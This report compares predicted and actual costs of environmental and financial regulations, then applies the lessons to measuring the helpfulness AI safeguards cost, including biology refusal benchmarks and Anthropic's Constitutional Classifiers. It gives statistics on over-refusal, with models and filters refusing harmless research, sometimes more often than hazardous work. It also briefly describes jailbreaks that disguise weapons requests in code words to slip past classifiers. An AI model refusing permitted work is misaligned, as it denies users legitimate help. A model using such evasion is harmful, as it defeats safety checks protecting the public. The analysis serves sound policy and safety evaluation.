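Other overestimates look strategic. In 1970 Lee Iacocca, the president of Ford, called the Clean Air Act "a threat to the entire American economy and to every person in America". In Ford's annual report for the same year, he and the chairman, Henry Ford II, told shareholders they had no doubt that the industry would keep growing. Coleman (2016), in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?*, tested whether companies do this regularly by comparing what they wrote to EPA about its yearly renewable fuel targets between 2009 and 2013 with what they told investors. Oil companies, which the targets would hurt, described significantly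 more harmful effects to EPA than to investors. Ethanol companies, which stood to gain, were cautiously optimistic with both.

*More Walk, Less Talk*, a reply to Coleman, attributes the mixed messages more to the complexity of large organisations than to duplicity. Regulators get the gloomier message either way, so the cause matters less to them than it might seem. But Coleman counted statements, and regulators can't use that count to work out how many dollars to subtract from an estimate.

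In 1994, California's air agency expected the technology for the state's low-emission vehicle rule to add $114 to the cost of a car, while the industry expected $788. The agency's 1998 survey found an actual cost of $83, so the inflation ratio was about 1.4 for the agency and 9.5 for the industry. Much of the gap between the two predictions arose because the agency and the industry treated indirect costs differently. A separate study of the actual cost disagreed with the agency's survey for the same reason. A regulator needs to check that the predicted and actual costs cover the same things before concluding that a firm has exaggerated ninefold.

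### The sulphur dioxide programme

The best-known example of an exaggerated cost estimate comes from the American programme to reduce acid rain. In 1990 Congress limited the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and let them trade permits to emit one ton each. Early industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999, so the industry seems to have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

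Harrington and colleagues consider that comparison misleading. They cite the economist Dallas Burtraw, who thought the actual permit price of about $125 should be compared with a forecast of $250. That forecast was twice the actual price. The highest industry claim, $1,500, was six times the forecast and therefore twelve times the actual price.

Several things explain the factor of two. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust, broke down less often than engineers had expected and removed about 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide instead of 80 to 85 percent. Plant operators also found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, when analysts had assumed 5 percent. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states. This and other changes unrelated to the programme would have cut emissions by about two million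 tons anyway.

Some of this was due to the programme. Permit trading let a plant profit from small extra cuts, which gave operators a reason to experiment with coal blending. Competition from the railways also encouraged blending, but the programme was not responsible for cheap rail transport. Harrington and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

Monahan, McFatridge and Whittaker-Cumming (2018), in *Do Environmental Regulations Cost as Much as We Think They Do?*, cite research by Chan and colleagues that compared the programme in 2002 with a uniform standard producing the same total emissions. Trading saved at least $200 million that year, only about 26 percent of what earlier studies had suggested. According to Morgenstern, almost a quarter of the generating units were not using their cheapest option, partly because of state regulations and politics. Chan and colleagues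 also found that trading had moved emissions towards the more densely populated eastern states. Trading added several billion dollars of health damage in a year, compared with a version of the programme in which plants used only their own permits.

The low permit price also makes total spending look lower than it was. In the first years, total spending was close to EPA's prediction. A permit price reflects the cost of removing one more ton, and that was cheap because many utilities had already paid for expensive scrubbers and were cutting emissions by more than the law required.

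Predictions of the total cost varied with who paid for them, but less than the $1,500 figure suggests. Monahan and colleagues list a prediction of $2.4 billion a year from a study for the National Wildlife Federation, an environmental group, and one of $4 billion to $5 billion from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. They compare these with actual costs of under $1 billion a year in the first phase. This comparison overstates the error, because the predictions were for the whole programme's goal of cutting ten million tons.

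### The delay argument

An industry's prediction may have been right at the time even if the later cost is lower and both are measured properly. Suppose an industry says a rule would bankrupt it, and the government responds by postponing the rule for some years. Meanwhile, engineers find a cheaper way to comply. When the rule takes effect, it costs little and looks like another case of an industry exaggerating. Harrington and colleagues argue that the cost would probably have been closer to the industry's figure if the government had imposed the rule at once.

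The history of CFCs supports this argument. Chemical companies worked hard on substitutes during the roughly two years EPA spent developing its rule, and RAND's cost estimate from before that period turned out too high. EPA published a new estimate in 1988. Its pessimistic version was accurate, but its optimistic version was too low, partly because governments later brought the deadlines forward. EPA had studied a 40 percent cut by 1994, but the country achieved it in 1990, before some of the cheaper substitutes were ready.

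Delay isn't always necessary or enough to make a rule easier to meet than predicted. The vinyl chloride industry had its new process within a year of a rule that one consultant had called infeasible. Vehicle inspection programmes started well after their 1992 deadline and still cost more than EPA had predicted.

A developer's claim about lost helpfulness should state what period it covers. The developer may be right that a classifier launched next week would block many harmless requests, but wrong that the same classifier would still do so in six months. Anthropic's biology safeguards for Fable 5 became far more precise between June and August. A regulator who lowers the developer's estimate because losses usually shrink over time should either allow that time before the rule takes effect or use the higher estimate for the first months.

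### Rules that cost more than predicted

EPA's cost estimate for its 2010 renewable fuel standard was one of the largest underestimates. The standard requires fuel suppliers to use set amounts of biofuel and to prove it with tradable credits. Morgenstern reports that in both 2013 and 2014, credit prices exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent, or fifteen times the estimate (an inflation ratio of about 0.07). Credit prices are an upper limit on the cost, and speculators probably drove up the peaks, but average prices were also well above what EPA predicted.

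EPA had relied on a technology that did not yet work on a large scale. It expected production of cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from grasses and farm waste, to grow from under 10 million gallons in 2011 to more than 4 billion in 2016. Production fell far short, and suppliers had to use more expensive biofuels. EPA also relied on a single forecast of energy prices, in which petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, so that using ethanol would save money. The two prices stayed close. Americans also bought less petrol than EPA expected, so suppliers sooner reached the limits on how much ethanol ordinary petrol may contain.

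Coleman studied this same programme. The oil companies gave EPA a bleaker account than they gave investors, yet EPA's own estimate was far too low. Coleman accepts that such warnings can be true.

EPA overestimated the savings from vehicle inspection. Its 1992 rule required stricter emissions tests, and the agency expected repairs to improve a failed car's fuel economy by 12.6 percent. In Arizona the improvement was 3.5 percent. Many repaired cars failed again, and drivers waited longer than EPA had assumed. The cost per car was only slightly higher than predicted, but pollution fell much less, so each ton removed cost far more than predicted.

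For the lead rule, OSHA also counted on new smelting technologies, but the only American smelter to use one of them, the Bergsoe process, went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Another, hydrometallurgy, was still "on the horizon" in 1995. As with cellulosic ethanol, the analysts had assumed that innovation would happen on time. Assuming no innovation made the vinyl chloride estimate too high, so neither assumption is safe. A regulator can at least ask whether anyone has made a new method work outside a laboratory.

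### Section 404

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 involved little engineering. It requires the managers of American public companies to assess their internal financial controls every year, and an outside auditor to check the assessment. Many companies thought the first cost estimate from their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was absurdly low. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the SEC's revised estimate was 383 hours of work and $91,000 a year for the average company, not including extra auditors' fees.

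That estimate was still much too low. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* reported that 217 companies spent an average of $4.36 million each in the first year: $1.34 million on internal work, $1.72 million on consultants, software and other suppliers, and $1.30 million on auditors. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, surveyed 90 very large companies and found an average of $7.8 million, or 0.1 percent of revenue.

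These figures aren't directly comparable with the SEC's. The SEC was estimating an average for all public companies, while the 217 companies had average revenues of $5 billion. The SEC's $91,000 also covered only internal work, as CFO later explained, so the closest comparison is with the $1.34 million, which is about fifteen times as much. Company size must explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

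The companies had underestimated the cost as well. In May 2003 they expected to spend about 6,000 hours each, but a later survey put the figure at about 15,000 (Journal of Accountancy, 2004). By July 2004 they expected to spend $3.14 million, 28 percent less than they actually spent. They disliked the rule and had reason to exaggerate its cost, but they seem not to have known how much work it would involve, partly because regulators had not finished writing the instructions for auditors at the time of the early surveys.

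The average cost later fell to $1.7 million in 2007, according to Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey*. The companies surveyed may have been different, but the drop is large enough to suggest that much of the first year's spending was a one-off. A regulator checking the companies' forecast in 2005 would have thought it too low, but might have thought it too high by 2008.

### Who gains from a high or a low figure

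Rules often cost less than predicted, while public building projects are notorious for costing more. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's infrastructure between the 1920s and 1960s, is said to have deliberately given legislators low figures, then returned with a cost several times higher once construction had started and they were too committed to refuse. In eight American cities, officials "grossly" underestimated the cost of new rail lines and overestimated the number of passengers, because federal subsidies favoured expensive rail projects over buses.

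Harrington and colleagues attribute the contrast to incentives. A public agency and its contractor both want the project to go ahead, so both benefit from a low estimate, and neither wants to draw attention to rising costs. A regulator and the firms it regulates are usually opponents, so the firms object publicly if the regulator's estimate is too low. Monahan and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence from a review for the European Commission that estimates tend to be too low for public works such as sewage plants and may be too high for private companies' compliance costs. But an older study of American federal water projects found that planners overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them.

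Estimates can also be too low without any dishonesty. Suppose three designs for a bridge would each cost $100 million, but engineers estimate them at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The planner picks the one with the lowest estimate, and the bridge goes 25 percent over budget even though the estimates were right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. The same thing can happen when an AI developer compares several safeguards and adopts the one that seems to reduce helpfulness least.

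Harrington and colleagues do not explain why new technology, if it makes rules cheaper, rarely seems to make public projects cheaper too. A likely reason is that a rule often sets a result and lets firms choose how to reach it, whereas a city that has ordered a particular railway has to build that railway.

Motives also differ between firms. The chemical company du Pont held patents on several promising substitutes for CFCs, and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to take customers from its competitors. Such a company has a reason to tell regulators that a ban would be cheap, although early estimates of the cost of the phase-out were still too high. Large firms may also welcome a strict rule if smaller competitors would find it harder to meet. An AI developer that already has a good classifier could have a similar interest in a law that made classifiers compulsory, and its estimate would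 then need to be checked in case it was too low.

The kind of rule matters too. Harrington and colleagues cite an economic model in which firms understate their costs if the government plans to charge a fee for pollution, and overstate them if it plans to issue tradable permits. A government that thinks cutting pollution is cheap will expect a low fee to be enough, while one that thinks it is expensive will issue more permits. The economist who built the model also designed a scheme that combines fees and permits so that firms do best by reporting their costs truthfully.

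### Signs of a high or a low miss

The table lists features that a regulator can check before a rule takes effect. The evidence for each comes from a few cases, and the features overlap, so they can't be added up. The renewable fuel standard, for example, had tradable credits like the sulphur dioxide programme, but it also required particular kinds of fuel, and the credits did not make up for a shortage of one of those fuels.

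Predictions about AI safeguards can be too high or too low, depending on what the rule requires. If a rule required a developer to keep successful attacks below a certain rate, the developer could keep improving its classifier, so an early estimate of lost helpfulness would probably be too high. If the rule instead required a person to review every flagged conversation, it would resemble section 404, and even a developer that opposed the rule might underestimate the cost.

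| Feature | The estimate is more likely too high | The estimate is more likely too low |
|---|---|---|
| Room to innovate | The estimate assumes existing methods, and cheaper ones are in development (vinyl chloride, CFC-12) | The estimate relies on a method that nobody has made work at scale (cellulosic ethanol, lead smelting) |
| What the rule fixes | A result that firms can reach in any way (sulphur dioxide) | A set procedure or product (section 404, renewable fuel) |
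| Time allowed | Years pass between the estimate and the deadline (the 1986 CFC estimate) | The deadline is close or moves forward (the 1988 CFC estimate) |
| Kind of work | Engineering that firms can redesign (vinyl chloride) | Paperwork, audits, inspections and repairs (section 404, vehicle inspection) |
| Expected savings | The estimate leaves out useful side effects (cotton dust) | The estimate subtracts savings that nobody has yet seen (vehicle inspection, renewable fuel) |
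| Who made the estimate | A firm resisting the rule, or an agency that wants a safe upper limit | A promoter of the project, or a firm that would gain from the rule |

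## How to measure what a safeguard costs in helpfulness

In California's dispute over low-emission cars, the industry predicted a far higher cost than the state did, partly because the two sides treated indirect costs differently. Estimates of the helpfulness lost to an AI safeguard can diverge even more easily, because helpfulness has no agreed unit. Before a regulator can check a claimed loss, it must agree with the developer on a baseline, what counts as a loss, and a denominator (the total of which the loss is a share). To use the loss in the gross disproportion test, they must also put a money value on it.

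### The baseline

Recent papers often measure the alignment tax with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They take the model's score before safety training and subtract its score afterwards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

alignment tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe is the model after safety training. A pretrained model has learned to predict text, but nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. A positive result means that the model got worse, and a negative one means that it got better.

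In their experiments, however, Sun and colleagues started from versions of two freely downloadable models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, that already followed instructions. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Llama scored 67.3 before the extra safety training and 57.1 after it. With a gentler method, which removes from each training step the part most likely to harm general abilities, Llama scored 60.3. That is about 7 points lower than the original model's score, but about 3 points higher than the score after ordinary safety training. So a developer that replaces a crude safeguard with a better one can truthfully report a negative alignment tax, even though users still have a weaker model than they would with no safeguard.

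The pretrained model in the formula is rarely a good baseline. It tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so the comparison credits safety training with improvements that came from learning to follow instructions. On some tasks, the comparison is instead biased against safety training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that pretrained models were better at picking random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and creative writing. For example, models with further training picked the number 7 too often. But that training taught them to follow instructions as well as to be safe, so the safety training may not have caused the loss of randomness.

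A model that follows instructions is a better baseline, but its developer has usually given it some safety training already, so the comparison leaves out any helpfulness lost in that training. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from Zephyr-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions without any explicit safety training.

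For most regulatory decisions, the right baseline is the same model with only the disputed safeguard removed. A developer can switch off a classifier for a test, but has to train a second model to measure the effect of safety training. Comparing the model with a rival's product helps predict whether customers will leave, but it can't isolate the safeguard's effect on helpfulness because the two products also differ in ability, price and speed.

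### What to count

Researchers use "safety tax" for several different quantities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both the loss of general ability and the difficulty of adding the safety method to a developer's training process. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of questions about culture in 16 countries, the tax is the models' refusal rate on sensitive questions (23.9 percent) minus their rate on harmless ones (12.4 percent), or 11.5 points. This calculation includes no comparison with a model that lacks the safeguard. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which rules out a result of zero in advance.

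General benchmarks can detect a loss of ability, but results vary by test. After ordinary safety training, Llama lost 10 points on IFEval and 1 point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and gained nearly 2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. General benchmarks are much worse at detecting false positives, because they contain few requests that a biology or hacking classifier would block. To count them, the developer needs a sample of real requests and someone qualified to judge which were harmless.

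A fallback is harder to measure than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. A count of refusals would miss this entirely. The developer could instead have both models answer a sample of the flagged requests, and ask experts to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The average loss is then

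share of requests flagged × (quality of the full model's answer − quality of the fallback's answer).

If the classifier flags 10 percent of requests, and on those requests the full model's answers score 80 out of 100 and the fallback's score 60, the average loss across all requests is 2 points. If the flagged requests were refused outright and refusals scored zero, the average loss would be 8 points.

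Benchmark scores don't measure delay or extra computing either. A classifier that reads every request may slow down users whom it never blocks. Better safety training can also take longer. Sun and colleagues' gentler method reduced the performance tax but increased the development tax, because training took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for the ordinary method.

### The denominator

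Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 5,000 of them, or 0.5 percent. Virology makes up 1 percent of the traffic, which is 10,000 requests, and all the wrong blocks happen to be there. The classifier is then blocking half of all virology requests. In general,

wrong blocks in a field = overall rate × (field's share of wrong blocks ÷ field's share of traffic).

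Here that is 0.5 percent × (100 ÷ 1), or 50 percent. If only 40 percent of the wrong blocks were in virology, the rate there would be 20 percent. Developers will correctly quote 0.5 percent when launching the model and 50 percent when fighting a rule. OpenAI expected its fallback to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but it also said that developers and security professionals were likely to notice.

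The unit matters as well as the group. AI agents carry out long tasks by making many requests in a row, and Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, point out that one refusal can make the whole task fail. If an agent needs 20 requests and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a wrong block, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

A third possible denominator is everything the classifier blocks. If it stops 50 dangerous requests along with the 5,000 harmless ones, 99 percent of its blocks are mistakes. That share is high mostly because dangerous requests are rare, and it doesn't measure how many users the classifier inconveniences.

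### Refusals in biology

Three groups published tests of refusals in biology in 2026. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the protein. One task is to design a molecule that binds to a given protein. That protein is human in the harmless version, from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls in the dual-use version (useful for both research and weapons). They gave the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and used other AI models to classify the answers. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across the models.

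The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column is Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones would score 1, and one that refused both equally often would score 0.

| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
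| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety, because it would rank Kimi first for refusing almost everything. Grok ranked seventh of the 19 models by refusal rate but first by J. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use ones, which Weidener and colleagues call a regression. They may be right, but the test measured lost helpfulness much better than any gain in safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and the test did not include jailbreaks.

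J gives a wrong refusal the same weight as a dangerous answer, which few regulators would do. It also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 with the dual-use prompts but 0.92 with a separate set of 15 plainly dangerous ones. A regulator should therefore ask for both refusal rates, not just J.

Even the refusal rate for harmless prompts is an average over very different tasks. Anthropic's four models refused 10 percent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 84 percent of harmless requests to design an enzyme. The rate also excludes watered-down answers. Across 18 of the 19 models, 20 percent of responses to harmless prompts were refusals, and about 38 percent were either refusals or answers that left out something substantive, though some of those omissions may have had nothing to do with safety.

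### Is the cost inherent in safety?

Many of the models at the bottom of the 0.1 to 94.6 percent range also answer dangerous requests, so the range doesn't show that developers could add safeguards without making models less helpful. Llama 3.3 refused the plainly dangerous prompts only once in 75 attempts. A fairer comparison includes only models that reliably refuse such prompts. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* website lists nine, and they refuse between 3 and 91 percent of harmless prompts, so a model can reliably refuse plainly dangerous prompts while refusing few harmless ones.

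Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. When they retested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2 July, weeks after the first test, it refused 73.5 percent of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5 percent. Its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Google had added filtering outside the model between the two tests, so the first test is close to the ideal baseline, which is the same model without the safeguard.

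But in the same test, the models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also refused more of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the dangerous prompts, more than any other model, and answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless ones, fewer than any other. Most models answered over 98 percent of the harmless prompts. Sonnet's wrong refusals were mainly on harmless topics that border on dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. SecureBio, which built the test, calls the trade-off "real but bounded" in its summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, and expects that defining the boundary more clearly will reduce it.

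The trade-off looks worse when the danger is hidden. Wintermute and colleagues wrote 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that an attached file shows to be a toxin. They took 61 legitimate tasks from published research, including one to design molecules that bind cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. They tested 16 combinations of model and harness (the software that lets a model open files and use tools). The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from the developers' filters rather than the models, and the filters seemed to react to words like "pathogen".

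LatchBio, a biology software company that helped build the test, followed up by running six freely available classifiers on 73 of the tasks (*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*). Llama Guard 4 caught 76 percent of the hazardous tasks but also blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate ones. Shieldstral rated legitimate tasks as more dangerous, on average, than hazardous ones, so making it stricter would mainly block more legitimate research. By contrast, LatchBio found that Grok 4.6, unlike any other model it had tested, refused more than half of the hazardous tasks while answering more than half of the legitimate ones. Grok did this mostly by reasoning about the purpose of the work, and its scores on LatchBio's other biology benchmarks did not fall.

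Much of the measured loss in helpfulness therefore seems to come from imprecise safeguards, and developers can reduce it. Some loss probably remains for requests that closely resemble dangerous ones, and none of these tests measures its size.

Refusal rates for the same model also differ widely between the tests. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 percent of harmless prompts in RefusalBench and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent, but each refused about 2 percent at most in BioTIER. One likely reason is that RefusalBench's prompts ask for detailed design work, while BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. Another could be filters on the services researchers used to access the models. Either way, a developer can't present a benchmark percentage as the share of real biologists' requests that its safeguard blocks.

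### From blocked requests to lost value

The helpfulness lost when a safeguard wrongly blocks a request depends on what the user does next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using conversation logs from 15 models. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, so Kireyev could compare what users did after each response. The data allowed 13 precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though one of these estimates was positive, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request.

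Whether a user sends another message is a poor measure of how much they benefited. A user who retries five times has lost time but is counted as continuing, and one who leaves may find the answer elsewhere within a minute. Kireyev measured only whether users continued the conversation, not whether they later cancelled their accounts. The study also covered only prompts with some sign of risky content.

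To estimate the lost benefit, a regulator has to subtract what users obtain in other ways. Take the 5,000 wrong blocks from the virology example. Suppose each answer would have been worth $40 to the user, and users' time is worth $60 an hour. In 3,000 cases the user rephrases the request and gets the answer five minutes later, at a cost of $5. In 1,500 cases the user gets it from a rival's model after ten minutes, at a cost of $10. In the other 500 the user gives up and loses the full $40. The total loss is

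3,000 × $5 + 1,500 × $10 + 500 × $40 = $50,000.

A developer that valued every block at $40 would claim $200,000, an inflation ratio of 4.

Lost revenue is another quantity. If 100 of these users cancel a $20 monthly subscription, the developer loses $2,000 a month. If they move to a rival, the rival gains most of that revenue, and the only harm to users as a whole is the trouble of switching and any difference in quality. A user who keeps paying but can no longer do the work may lose a great deal, even though the developer loses no revenue.

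When people can switch to another model, a safeguard causes less loss of helpfulness but also prevents less harm. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in BioTIER, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. If a regulator lowers the estimate of lost helpfulness because biologists can use another model, it should also lower the estimate of prevented harm, because attackers can switch too. A rule that binds every developer leaves fewer alternatives, so each wrong block hinders legitimate work more and each correct block prevents more harm.

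### Common errors

Combining scores can produce misleading figures. Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" of 34 percent for Qwen after two stages of ordinary safety training, but that average includes safety tests. Qwen's IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 over the same training. Sun and colleagues warn readers to look at the individual results.

Some measurement problems come from the benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together for small differences to mean much. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A claim that a safeguard had "no measurable effect" may therefore mean only that the test could not have detected one.

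Refusal rates can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Weidener and colleagues tried four other versions of the system prompt on five models, and refusal rates for the three models not made by Anthropic changed by 27 to 87 percentage points. Models also change after release. GPT-5.5 refused 67 percent of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in May and 52 percent in July. A figure without a date and a description of the setup is therefore hard to check.

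| Error | Effect on the claimed cost | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with an older safeguard instead of none | Too low | The developer reports an "improvement" over the previous version |
| Comparing with a pretrained model or a rival's product | Either way | The two systems differ in more than the safeguard |
| Averaging safety and helpfulness scores together | Too low | The average rises while individual helpfulness scores fall |
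| Using a test that can't detect the loss | Too low | Leading models all score about the same, or few test prompts would trigger the safeguard |
| Averaging over all traffic | Too low for the affected users | There is no breakdown by field or type of task |
| Testing only requests near the boundary | Too high for users in general | The developer doesn't say what share of real traffic such requests make up |
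| Counting a fallback or a partial answer as a full answer | Too low | The developer gives a refusal rate but no comparison of answer quality |
| Ignoring random variation | Either way | There is one run per prompt and no error range |
| Using an old or unusual setup | Either way | The date, system prompt or model version is missing |
| Treating every block as a total loss | Too high | There is no estimate of how many users retry or go elsewhere |
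| Treating lost sales as lost benefit | Either way | The figure is in revenue or subscriptions |

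## What AI safeguards were first said to cost and what they cost later

Nobody seems to have compared the predicted and actual costs of AI safeguards, as Harrington and colleagues did for environmental rules. Developers rarely publish a forecast of what a safeguard will cost, so there is little to compare with the outcome. The nearest substitute is to compare a developer's earlier and later reports of the same safeguard's cost. Only a few safeguards have more than one such report, and most of the figures come from Anthropic.

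An early measurement describes the system that was tested and doesn't predict how later ones will perform. If a classifier wrongly blocks 40 percent of requests this year and its successor wrongly blocks 2 percent next year, the first figure was still accurate for the first classifier. It misleads only people who assume that the error rate will stay the same.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that an AI model writes to fit a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44 percent of the traffic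 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the researchers called impractically high. They had made it very strict because they first wanted to find out whether the method could withstand determined attackers.

An improved version with the same constitution had a refusal rate of about 1.74 percent, roughly one twenty-fifth of the earlier rate. The better-known figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, comes from a third version, which had less to block because it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that this increase, 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

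Developers partly choose these refusal rates. A classifier scores each request, and the developer sets the cutoff score for blocking it. For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives in public collections of test prompts, then chose the cutoffs that stopped the most attacks within those limits. A developer can reach almost any refusal rate this way, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the classifier still stops attacks. This one did in automated tests, where the guarded model blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers.

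The chemical-weapons version also added 23.7 percent to the cost of computing. This was a calculation from Anthropic's prices, not a measurement on working servers. Anthropic charges by the token, a word or piece of a word, and at the time it charged five times as much for a token that a model wrote as for one that it read. The classifiers read everything and write almost nothing, so the extra cost is roughly

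r × (N + M) ÷ (N + 5M),

where N is the number of tokens in the request, M is the number in the answer, and r is the price of the classifier's underlying model divided by the price of the model it guards. Requests averaged 19,323 tokens (including earlier conversation and attached files) and answers averaged 607. The classifiers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost about 27 percent as much as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were guarding. With those numbers the formula gives about 24 percent.

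In its summary, Anthropic said only that the prototype used "a lot of computational resources". The prototype's classifiers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, so r was 1 and the formula gives an overhead of roughly 89 percent. If that is right, just switching to a smaller model removed almost three quarters of the overhead.

### A cheap screen and an expensive check

The next version needed more computing, because attackers had found ways round the first. Some asked the model to answer in code, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the new classifier needed 50 percent more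 computing than the old pair. If the old pair added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, the new classifier would have added about 36 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost by giving most requests only a cheap check. The average cost per request is

cost of the screen + share of requests flagged × cost of the full check.

In the first two-stage system, the screen used a third as much compute as the full check and sent about 10 percent of traffic on to it, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a full check. In the final system, the screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. The probe flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic, which lowered the average to about 0.055 of a full check, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. The full check itself also came to need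 about a third as much compute, because Anthropic had moved to a newer model and improved the software around it.

| System | Computing (old pair = 100) | Share of all traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

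According to the paper's abstract, the final system uses 40 times less compute than the single classifier, which needs the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the old pair of classifiers, which Anthropic had been trying to improve on, it uses about 29 times less.

Anthropic's January 2026 summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the extra computing at about 1 percent of the cost of running the model. That figure is for Claude Opus 4, a much more expensive model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, so the drop from 23.7 percent to 1 percent reflects both a cheaper safeguard and a more expensive model. The comparison in the table avoids this problem.

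The summary also reports an "87% drop" in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The first figure comes from a 2025 sample of conversations and a classifier for chemical weapons, and the second from a month of requests to a later model and a classifier that also covers other weapons. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, a drop of about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it, which Anthropic accepted in return for much less computing and, apparently, better protection.

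The evidence that the final system protects better is weaker than the table's last column suggests. Attackers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts. At the old pair's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Still, nothing suggests that Anthropic reduced the classifiers' overhead by weakening their protection.

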